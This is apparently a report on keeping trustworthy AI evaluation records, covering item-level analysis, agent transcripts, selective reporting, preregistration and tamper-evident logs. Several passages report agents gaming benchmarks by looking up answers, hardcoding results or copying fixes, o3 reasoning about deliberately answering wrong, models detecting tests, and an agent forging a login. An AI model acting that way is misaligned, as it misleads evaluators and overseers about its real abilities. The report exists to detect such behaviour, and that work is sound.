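Even a record with every setting filled in can describe a bad test. Suppose 50 answers in the key to a 1,000-question test are wrong. A perfect model scores 95%, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key scores 100%. Someone who has only the two scores will pick the worse model, but with both models' answers they can list the questions on which the models disagree and find the 50 errors in an afternoon.

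To find such errors, a repository has to keep item-level results, meaning the input, output and score for each question. For an agent, it also has to keep the transcript, because two agents can submit the same answer after doing very different things.

### A repository built around questions

OpenEval is a public repository in which each entry is a single question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that it holds more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmark datasets and over 8 million responses, or about 36 per item. Some datasets have results from a few dozen models and others from thousands. The main sources so far are HELM and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

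Each entry holds the question as the benchmark's creators published it, followed by every response to it. Each response has a separate field for the input the model received, including any worked examples the harness added. If one tester sends a question alone and another puts five solved examples in front of it, both responses appear under the same question, and a reader can see that the inputs differed. Every Eval Ever's converter for HELM identifies a question by a hash of the whole prompt and the reference answer, so it would treat the two inputs as different questions.

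The identifiers nest in the same way. In OpenEval's example from WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, the item is "wildbench_20260220T224823Z_0", which combines the benchmark's name, the time the item entered the repository and its number. The identifier for a response from Gemini 3 Pro Preview adds "_gemini-3-pro-preview_0" to the end, so anyone who has it can remove that suffix to find the question. The entry also includes the response's score of 0.78, the name of the model that graded it (GPT-4o) and the checklist GPT-4o used.

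Including the entry time has a drawback. If somebody adds WildBench again next year, the same question will probably get a second identifier, and an analyst will have to compare the texts to notice the duplicate.

### Questions that fail to separate good models from bad

Jiang and colleagues used item-level results to check the quality of two benchmarks. They took 66 models from before November 2023 that had answered 567 MMLU questions, and 72 models from after June 2024 that had answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. For each question they calculated the models' average score and the question's discrimination, the correlation between the models' scores on that question and their total scores on all the others.

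A question's discrimination is well above zero if strong models tend to get it right and weak ones get it wrong. One MMLU question reached 0.84. Two others had values near or below zero, and models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. A wrong answer key would have that effect, because the better models would give the right answer and be marked wrong. An ambiguous question might have the same effect.

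The results, grouped by average score, were:

| Average score on the question | MMLU questions | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro questions on which every model got the same score, since these have no discrimination to calculate.

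Average discrimination across all the questions in the table was about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a less noisy test, and this suggests that it is. But models averaged 80% or more on over a third of its questions, so much of the test is too easy to tell current models apart.

On each of the 144 MMLU questions in the top row, the models averaged less than 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and strong models did no better than weak ones. Some of the questions may simply have tempting wrong answers, but reviewers should check the answer keys for these 144 first.

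Different models took the two tests, so the difference in results could come from better questions, the change in models, or both. Related models also share training data, so 72 models provide less evidence than 72 independent ones would. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by enlarging the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and repeating the calculation with each developer's models left out in turn. Leaving out any of the five largest developers barely changed which questions looked good or bad.

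They also found a problem with a whole benchmark. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, has 1,000 questions on simple deduction. A typical one states which animals fear which others, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right. They found three, which largely matched the animal in the correct answer. A model inclined to answer "wolf" would get many questions right without deducing anything, so its score would partly measure that inclination.

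### Rerunning HELM question by question

Item-level results also help when someone repeats a test and gets a different score. Batzner and colleagues reran Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on fourteen HELM benchmarks, which gave 42 comparisons with the official results. They were able to match questions by hash in 39 of them. They then compared the official and local scores for each matched question, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

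On WikiFact, which tests knowledge of facts, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. HELM runs this benchmark at temperature 1 and asks for five answers per question, so some disagreement is normal. If each run has a probability p of getting a question right, and chance in one run doesn't affect the other, the probability that their scores agree is:

p² + (1 − p)²

If p were 4% for every question, the two runs would agree on 92.3% of the questions, almost always because both were wrong. Both would be right on only 0.16%. Two runs can therefore have a high rate of agreement even when the model gets different questions right each time.

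Real questions vary in difficulty, which raises agreement between the two runs, because both tend to get easy ones right and hard ones wrong. The official files also hold only one answer per question, although the settings asked for five. The new files hold all five. Batzner and colleagues consider the results consistent with random sampling, but they can't rule out that a change in the software serving the models also contributed.

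The researchers could tell from the records that Pythia's official zeros on a reasoning benchmark came from empty answers to the same questions, but they needed HELM's lower-level files to find out why the answers were empty. Pythia had produced text, but each reply began with a line break. The settings treated a line break as a signal to stop, so HELM cut each reply to nothing before scoring it. The old version of HELM appears to have sent these requests to Together AI, whereas the rerun used Hugging Face's software.

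The three comparisons that failed were all on Entity-Matching, where the change in row order had given the two sides different examples. Both sets used the same question numbers, so an analyst who matched them by number would have paired all 1,000 and compared answers to unrelated questions. Batzner and colleagues could not establish the cause from the records, so they confirmed it with an experiment. HELM's recipe produced the official examples with a 2023 version of pandas, a data-processing library, and the other set with the newer version.

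Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, whose answers to some questions had changed. The cause could be the weights, quantisation, tokenisation or text-generation code. The records weren't detailed enough to determine which.

### What agents did to get their scores

An agent's final answer shows much less about how it worked than its transcript does. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They kept every transcript and examined those from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour a researcher describes.

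In eight documented cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, on Hugging Face or in a paper. On other tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the checks. These runs count as successes in an average score, although the agent never did the task.

Failures could differ just as much. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give an agent zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's card details, but a company would care a great deal about the difference.

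The most expensive discovery was that the official scaffold for TAU-bench, a simulated customer service desk, included worked examples taken from the test. Kapoor and colleagues learned this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped every result from that scaffold. Without the transcripts, those scores would probably have stayed on the leaderboard.

Errors in the same benchmark's airline tasks lowered scores instead. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a review that found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding in all five attempts) of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty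 tasks.

The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The corrected figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but their manual checks still make the original figure hard to defend.

Transcripts also show how agents responded when simulated customers pressed for refunds or upgrades that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to this pressure about four times as often. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, but the difference is enough reason for an airline to run more tests of its own before choosing between the two.

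In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They counted a shortcut as exploited only if they had evidence that the test exposed it, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. They found evidence of exploited shortcuts in 67.0% of transcripts from OpenAI's Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab.

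Only some cases have a comparison score for the same task without the shortcut. In those cases, the score with the shortcut was higher by 0.45 to 1.00. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 1.00 means that the agent owed its whole score to the shortcut. Because the range covers only these cases, it doesn't describe a typical transcript.

In one case, the task was to find an efficient way of sorting numbers. The agent submitted a published solution with 60 steps and got full marks, and its transcript had no sign of a search. A skilled agent might have found a solution of the same length by itself, so the submission alone could not show whether this agent had done so. Shao and colleagues' method needs the task's rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output. A repository that keeps transcripts but discards the submitted files would leave such an audit incomplete.

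Few people have time to read every transcript. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether models could do it for them. Their scanners, prompts that ask a model to look for one type of flaw, found real problems. In CORE-Bench, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels on a graph, but it read them in the plotting code instead. Another task had "blue" as its correct answer and marked "light blue" wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human fix in the project's version history and copied it.

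The best scanner caught 93% of the confirmed cases in which an agent could pass a task by guessing, while the worst caught 17% of the cases in which tools had failed. Scanners also raised many false alarms, often because they misinterpreted the task. For example, CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software that the agent has to install, and scanners reported this as a fault. The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts before giving their own, so the true error rates may be higher. Scanners are useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read, and a record should keep scanners' findings separate from those that a person has confirmed.

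### Signs that a model suspects a test

Transcripts can also show that a model was reasoning about the test itself. In one example from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get some wrong on purpose. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that o3 was bad at physics.

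A model may behave more carefully when it suspects it is being tested than it would with a customer. Testers could check for this by comparing transcripts that show signs of suspicion with those that don't. But if 96% of transcripts showed such signs, a test with 500 transcripts would have only about 20 without them, too few for a reliable comparison.

Signs that a model suspects it is being tested matter most when someone compares versions. Suppose a model's safety score rises from 90% to 97%, while the share of transcripts with such signs rises from 30% to 90%. The new version may be safer, or it may just be better at recognising tests. A record should therefore give the number of transcripts with these signs and explain how the testers looked for them. It should also state whether the testers could read the model's reasoning, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in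 its answer.

### Who may read the files

The strongest reason to restrict access is that published answers can ruin a test. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model can also look them up during the test, as agents did on AssistantBench.

Publishing some transcripts would also be dangerous. In a security test that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 remembered a secret key built into a data-analysis program and used it to forge a login. That weakness was already public, but a transcript of an attack on an unknown weakness, or of a model solving a hard step in making a pathogen, would show readers how to do the same. Other transcripts contain personal data or a company's confidential prompts.

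Some researchers want benchmark creators to stop publishing test data in plain text. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy would widen the gap between the companies that own tests and everyone else. They argue that publishing the questions lets developers filter them out of their training data and lets outsiders look for signs of contamination. This argument is persuasive for MMLU, whose questions have been online for years, but less so for a new test, because filtering depends on the developer's goodwill and nobody can withdraw the answers once they are published.

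They also oppose replacing benchmarks with competitions that use fresh problems, since results on changing problems are hard to reproduce or compare. But they accept that some questions should stay hidden, that some data should go only to registered researchers, and that owners may delay a release, for example by one round of testing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these controls work.

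A repository could combine them in three tiers:

| Tier | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Scores, settings, known faults, and right or wrong for each numbered question | Anyone |
| Restricted | Questions, reference answers and ordinary responses | Registered researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them |
| Supervised | Hazardous, personal or confidential transcripts | Named inspectors, working on the owner's computers without taking copies |

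Outsiders can use the public tier to find suspect questions in a secret test. The discrimination analysis of MMLU needs only the models' scores on each question, so outsiders could repeat it on the secret test, find that the scores on question 374, for example, are odd, and ask the owner to check it. They couldn't detect a problem like the one with bAbI's animals without the answers.

Holding some questions back also lets owners check for contamination. Suppose a new model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the hidden ones. The hidden questions could simply be harder, but contamination becomes much more likely if models that predate the test's publication scored the same on both sets.

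Supervised inspection works only if the inspectors choose what they read. They should pick transcripts at random and read a fair number. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who spots 80% of flaws can safely conclude that fewer than 5% of transcripts are flawed after reading about 75 and finding no flaws. If 5% were flawed, the person would have a 4% chance of finding a flaw in each transcript, and the chance of finding none in 75 would be 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. A scanner that catches half the flaws would need about 120 transcripts. The EU's Code of Practice requires only five samples, which would include a flawed transcript just 23% of the time if 5% were flawed.

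Redaction lets more people read a transcript, but it can remove the evidence they need. If someone blacks out the commands in a security test, a reader cannot tell whether the agent broke in or found the answer in a file. The owner should keep the original in the supervised tier and note in the redacted copy what is missing.

### Storage and deletion

Transcripts can cost far more to read than to store. Those in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Having a model read them all once, at $3 per million tokens, would cost about $7,500. Some newer agent tests use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens on a single task, according to Mohl and colleagues, so one reading could cost up to $3,000 per task. Much of that total is text the agent reread at every step, and keeping only one copy of it would reduce both storage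 and reading costs.

Jiang and colleagues suggest reducing the work for contributors with converters and automatic checks, and having several institutions share the hosting under common rules. They note that this would still need steady funding for access requests, corrections and support.

Deletion rules are still needed, because personal and hazardous material becomes a bigger liability the longer it is kept. A sensible rule is to keep full transcripts for as long as anyone relies on the score, because faults like the one in TAU-bench may be found only after the test is over. After that, the owner could keep the scores for each question and a random sample of about 100 transcripts, and delete the rest. A later reader could still find a common fault in the sample, though probably not one as rare as the eight looked-up answers on AssistantBench. The sample has to be random because nobody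 can estimate how often anything happened from only the transcripts that staff found interesting.

Nobody can delete a record from Every Eval Ever once maintainers have accepted it, which would be a problem if the record contained a patient's name. A repository can avoid this problem by putting sensitive text in a separate file. If the owner deletes that file, the record remains, with the score and the date and reason for the deletion.

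## Recording tests that are never published

A repository is complete if it records every evaluation run that took place, including runs that crashed, were abandoned or had unfavourable results. Completeness in this sense doesn't depend on whether each record has all its fields filled in. When an owner deletes an old transcript under a written rule, the record of the run remains, but if nobody recorded the run, later readers won't know to ask about it.

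An incomplete repository can mislead even if every record in it is accurate. This is well documented in medicine, where a company seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those that journals never publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) lists seven such trials of the antidepressant vilazodone. Journals published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. Both published results were consistent with the FDA's own conclusions, but a doctor who read every published trial would not have known about the five negative ones.

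### The best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, each of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run. The developer tests each variant on 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.45 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true 70%, so the developer can expect its best result to be about 72.9%. If it publishes only that result, the published record can be correct in every field and still overstate the model's ability by about 2.9 points.

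| Variants tested | Expected best score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | none |
| 3 | 71.2% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 72.2% | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 72.9% | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 73.6% | 3.6 points |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few variants, so a limit on unpublished tests has to be low to do much good.

The table assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which is unlikely when all the variants answer the same questions. If those questions happen to suit this family of models, every variant will score too high together, so only the part of the error that differs between variants contributes to the overstatement from picking the best one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected overstatement from picking the best of 27 falls by half, to about 1.45 points (2.9 × √(1 − 0.75)), and if all the variants give identical answers, it falls to zero.

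Real variants also differ in ability. If their true abilities vary by as much as the random error does, the top score will be about 4.1 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. The top score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but someone who has all 27 scores can do so fairly well, because scores that vary no more than chance predicts probably come from equally good models. The developer could also show how much of the lead is real by testing the winner once on 1,000 new questions and publishing the result, whatever it is.

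### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. A model with a 17-point lead over another would win about 52% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To look for unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, in which the models answered questions about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. They also found 10 from Google and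 one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. A provider could see how its variants scored and release only the one it preferred, while the other scores stayed private.

How much a provider gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation inconsistently, putting the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation's results depend on how much the variants' scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen that figure arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, because doubling the variation doubles the gain.

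The researchers' experiment on the real site is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. But a provider that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

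Arena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the estimate would be about 19 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena shares a result. Arena adds that the bias fades as visitors vote on the released model. If it weights old and new votes equally, 3,000 new votes would cut the 11 points to about 5.5. A lucky score on a fixed benchmark doesn't fade this way, because the questions stay the same.

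The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena says it published the policy in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They disclose this and say that the study included Cohere's private tests on the main ranking. Neither side disputes that the public never saw most of the unreleased variants' scores.

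A published score can also belong to a model that isn't publicly available. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that the Llama 4 entry was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the public version to the site.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, providers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during the test. The main change came in September 2025 when, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had taken part anonymously before its release. Arena had originally proposed this label only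 for providers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had promised to keep it until 2,000 new votes came in. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model, but the label stays only until there are "enough" new votes. Arena now also lists the models it has retired from voting. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list had only 47.

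A reader who sees the "preliminary" label still can't tell whether the model was the provider's only candidate or the best of 27. Arena could add the number of candidates without revealing anything about the other 26, and readers could then make a rough allowance for luck. This change would affect many entries, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

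### Finding the runs nobody reported

Arena knows about every test on its site because it runs them all. A company that tests its own models has to either rely on its staff to report each run or find another way to track the runs.

The easiest way to keep track of tests that are never published is to have the harness create a record before it sends the first question and add the score at the end. An abandoned run then leaves a record without a score. Inspect and EvalHub already save much of this automatically. But if an engineer copies the questions into a separate script and runs the test there, the repository will have no record of it.

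Consecutive run numbers make some gaps visible. A central service gives each run the next number before the harness can start, so if the repository has runs 412 and 414 but not 413, somebody has to explain the missing run. A team that numbers its runs after seeing the results can leave out the bad ones and still produce an unbroken list. Random identifiers, like those in Every Eval Ever, don't allow this check. The organisation also needs some protection against later changes to the list of runs.

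Neither method catches the engineer's separate script. The company can detect those runs by comparing its records with ones that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a provider's bill. Suppose the insurer's 500-question test of its claims rules uses 1,300 tokens per question, or 650,000 per run. The repository has 40 runs for March, which should have used 26 million tokens, but the bill for the testing account shows 39 million. The provider's usage log shows 12 bursts of exactly 500 requests that match no record in the repository, which account for 7.8 million of the 13 million extra tokens. The other 5.2 million came from failed requests and from engineers trying out single prompts. The company can then ask who made those 12 runs and why they aren't in the repository.

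This works only if testing has its own account, because 12 runs would be lost among millions of customers' requests. Small tests are also hard to see in a monthly token total. Under the assumptions Batzner and colleagues use for costs, a run of 1,000 short questions takes 120,000 tokens, or 0.3% of that bill, so hourly request counts are more useful than monthly token counts. A developer that runs models on its own machines could compare its records with the log of how computing time was allocated, though tests will be a small part of that log if the same machines also train models. A bill proves only that the runs happened, so if nobody kept the scores, the insurer has to repeat the tests to learn what they were.

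### Registering a test before running it

A complete log would show that a developer made 27 runs, but not which one it had meant to rely on. Preregistration fills this gap by having testers write down, before they see any results, what they will test, how they will score it and what would count as success. They then file the plan somewhere that records the date.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom testers have when they don't commit to a plan in advance. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. They could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them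 as a check on one another.

In her template, she asks researchers to report exact model versions, the full text of prompts, rules for handling refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study. Trying fifteen prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it, since the researchers may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the result they expected. Others could use published code to repeat the final experiment perfectly without learning about the other fourteen prompts.

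Vaccaro argues, against some economists, that preregistration is worth the trouble even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. She thinks cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can keep running them until something works. She is convincing about that temptation, but low cost also makes it easier to run the test first and register it afterwards.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed proposal for evaluations in general, a six-phase protocol. Testers set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then submit these to a time-stamped repository before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. They then file a final report beside the plan and explain every departure from it. Testers can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party, which would suit a company with an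 unreleased product.

Carro and colleagues want the protocol to expose choices that developers currently leave out of their reports. They looked at recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, and found very little about why developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others. A developer that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the 10 best results makes its model look better than it is, even though no individual score is inflated.

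To discourage people from registering tests they have already finished, Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for changes to the plan, which are hard to make once the results are in. Another safeguard is to register a test of models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its full method on 25 March 2026. The plan defined which future models from four companies would qualify, and the researchers later tested the six that did. They couldn't have seen those results when they registered the plan. Testers have to wait for new models, so this method doesn't help a company that has to decide about a model it already has.

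Plans also change for good reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), which audits how evaluation rules affect rankings, reports 147 logged amendments to its registered plan. A plan amended that often doesn't constrain researchers very tightly, but readers can check the log to see whether any change favoured a particular result.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of this reduces selective reporting in AI. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six cases, but five are existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that people can fill in the forms, but they don't show whether doing so changes what people publish.

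### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has tried registration for much longer. Requirements to register trials took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law also required sponsors to report the results of many trials on a public site, ClinicalTrials.gov. Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials of antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002 with 30 trials of those approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials that a journal had published with the same conclusion as the FDA rose from 11% to 47%. Journals overstated the benefit of the older drugs by 0.10 standard deviations and that of the newer drugs by 0.05.

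Registration probably helped, but this comparison can't prove it. The newer group had only 15 negative trials, and its trials were typically three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. The vilazodone results do fit the idea that registration helped, because Turner and colleagues give a registry number for both of its published trials and for none of the five unpublished ones.

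Many sponsors don't report trial results even when the law requires it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials that were due to have results on the site by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them within the legal limit of one year, and for 63.8% in total. Regulators could impose fines of over $10,000 a day but didn't appear to be doing so. The FDA (2026), which selected trials somewhat differently, still found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the requirement. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

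Although this registry is poorly enforced, DeVito and colleagues could use it to count 1,523 missing results and name the sponsor responsible for each, because the trials were listed before anyone knew how they would turn out. Nobody can calculate the same figure for AI evaluations, because AI has no comparable list.

A model test is easier than a drug trial to run secretly and register afterwards. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, whereas a model test can take minutes and involve one engineer. An AI company that relies on registration alone will probably do worse than the drug companies did, so it should also use automatic capture and checks against bills. It does have an easier way to enforce registration than fines, because its release committee can refuse to rely on a favourable score unless the team registered the run beforehand.

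### Exploratory and decisive runs

One objection to recording every run is that most aren't worth reading. A team might make 300 runs while it fixes its prompts and scoring, and only three may matter to a release committee. If all 300 look alike in the search results, someone will eventually quote a debugging run by mistake. Engineers may also test less if they expect managers to see every bad score.

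The team can avoid most of this by labelling its runs, as the International Network advises, and deciding before each one starts whether it is exploratory or decisive. The committee's search would then show only decisive runs by default, with a count of the exploratory ones. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, follows a similar rule. The researchers treated all cases before the formal test as diagnostic. Before that test, they fixed the dataset, the scoring and the stopping point, and limited how many times they could modify the system. They also kept every failed attempt.

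Labelling runs as exploratory or decisive is not enough if both kinds use the same questions. Suppose a team tries 27 variants in exploratory runs, picks the winner and registers a decisive run on the same 1,000 questions. If the model answers much as it did before, the decisive score will be inflated by nearly the same 2.9 points, even though the team followed the rules. *Aegix Pulse* rules that once researchers have seen the formal dataset, they can't use it to improve the system and then present it as fresh evidence. If new questions are too expensive, the harness can at least record how many earlier runs used the old ones.

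Some results matter even if the run was labelled exploratory. An average score from a debugging run means little, but if an agent deletes a customer's files during one, the team has learned that the agent is capable of doing so. The label should therefore determine which scores the committee may use to approve a system, but the team should report serious failures to the committee from any run.

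## Showing that records have not been changed

Even if a harness logs every run, someone with access to the files can change a score afterwards. Suppose the insurer requires 0.80 on its 500-question test of claims rules, and a model scores 0.71, or 355 right answers. Someone could change 0.71 to 0.81 in a few seconds, and the record would still pass validation. The release committee would have no reason to doubt it.

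### Ordinary controls and visible corrections

An organisation can make records much harder to tamper with by using controls that its accountants probably use already. It can keep the records in append-only storage, where staff can add files but not overwrite or delete them. It can also separate permission to write records from permission to approve them, so that the engineer who ran a test can't sign it off and recording a false score would take two people. Staff still need an open way to correct honest mistakes, because if they can't fix a typing error within the rules, they will eventually ask someone to turn the controls off.

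Every Eval Ever has detailed rules for corrections, which Batzner and colleagues present as a proposal not yet tested by a real dispute. Nobody may edit the content of an accepted record, because that would invalidate every analysis that had already used it. To correct a minor error, such as a typo in a model's name, someone adds a new record that supersedes the original. The original stays, and the two records link to each other. If a record was submitted by mistake or relies on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a short reason. If users find two conflicting records and can't tell from the metadata why they differ, the maintainers can ask for more details or flag a record as disputed.

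In their worked example, a contributor copies scores from a public leaderboard for agents. The records pass validation, but the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the harness and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor replies that the entry should stay because it was the authoritative public record at the time. Both sides agree on the metadata, so it can't settle the dispute. The maintainers keep the record, flag it as disputed with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to submit a new record from the current harness. They note the outcome in the change log but don't rule on which run is right.

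Developers rarely argue for a lower score for their own agent. A developer who wanted a higher score would also get a flag on the record, so objecting to an embarrassing result wouldn't remove it. But the flag goes into the free-form field for additional details, so a program that reads only the standard fields would use the disputed score as if nobody had objected. Adding a flag also changes the file's hash, so a committee that had cited the old hash would find a mismatch even though the score was the same. A standard status field in the index, separate from the record, would solve both problems.

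All these controls depend on whoever administers the storage. An administrator can often lift a restriction, edit a file and put the restriction back, and an outsider has only the company's word that nobody did. Tamper evidence lets other people detect such edits, although it doesn't prevent them.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The insurer's record contains the hash of its item-level file, so an engineer who wants 0.81 to look right has to change 50 wrong answers to right ones, compute the file's new hash and put that in the record, which might take ten minutes. The hash therefore gives little protection unless someone else has a copy of the original hash.

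A digital signature connects a hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the record's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. If a reviewer signs the record showing a score of 0.71, the engineer can't change the score without making the signature invalid. But the reviewer could sign a second version showing 0.81 and throw away the first, and readers would see only the second version, with a valid signature.

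In a hash chain, each new record includes the hash of the one before it. Changing record 3 changes its hash, which is part of record 4, so record 4 and every record after it have to change too. Anyone who wrote down the last hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the chain. But checking is slow, because to prove that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records, the repository has to supply all the later ones.

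### An eight-record tree

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a repository has eight records. It computes a hash for each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two hashes, then a single one, called the root.

Suppose a customer of the insurer has a copy of record 3 and the root, and wants to check that the record is in the repository. The customer computes the hash of record 3 and asks the insurer for three others:

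| Step | The customer has the hash of | The insurer supplies the hash of | Hashing the two together gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Records 3–4 |
| 2 | Records 3–4 | Records 1–2 | Records 1–4 |
| 3 | Records 1–4 | Records 5–8 | The root |

If the result matches the customer's root, record 3 is in the tree exactly as the customer has it. The customer never sees the other seven records.

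Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so eight records (2³) need three hashes and a million (just under 2²⁰) need 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million records is 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

A company could publish hashes of confidential results without publishing the results, but someone may be able to work out a short record from its hash. A competitor that knows everything in the record except the score could try all 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one produces the published hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

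### Why outsiders must hold the root

The customer's check is an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the tree with a particular root. It does not show that the tree is the same one as last month. Suppose the insurer publishes a root for four records, then changes the score in record 2, adds four more records and builds a new tree. Every record in the new tree, including the false one, has a valid inclusion proof against the new root.

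A consistency proof catches the change because it has to show that the later tree contains all of the earlier one. In this example, the proof is a single hash, covering records 5–8. Someone with the old four-record root hashes it with this one and should get the new root, but won't, because the insurer changed record 2. If the earlier tree had six records, the proof would need three hashes (for records 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8), from which the reader could calculate both roots.

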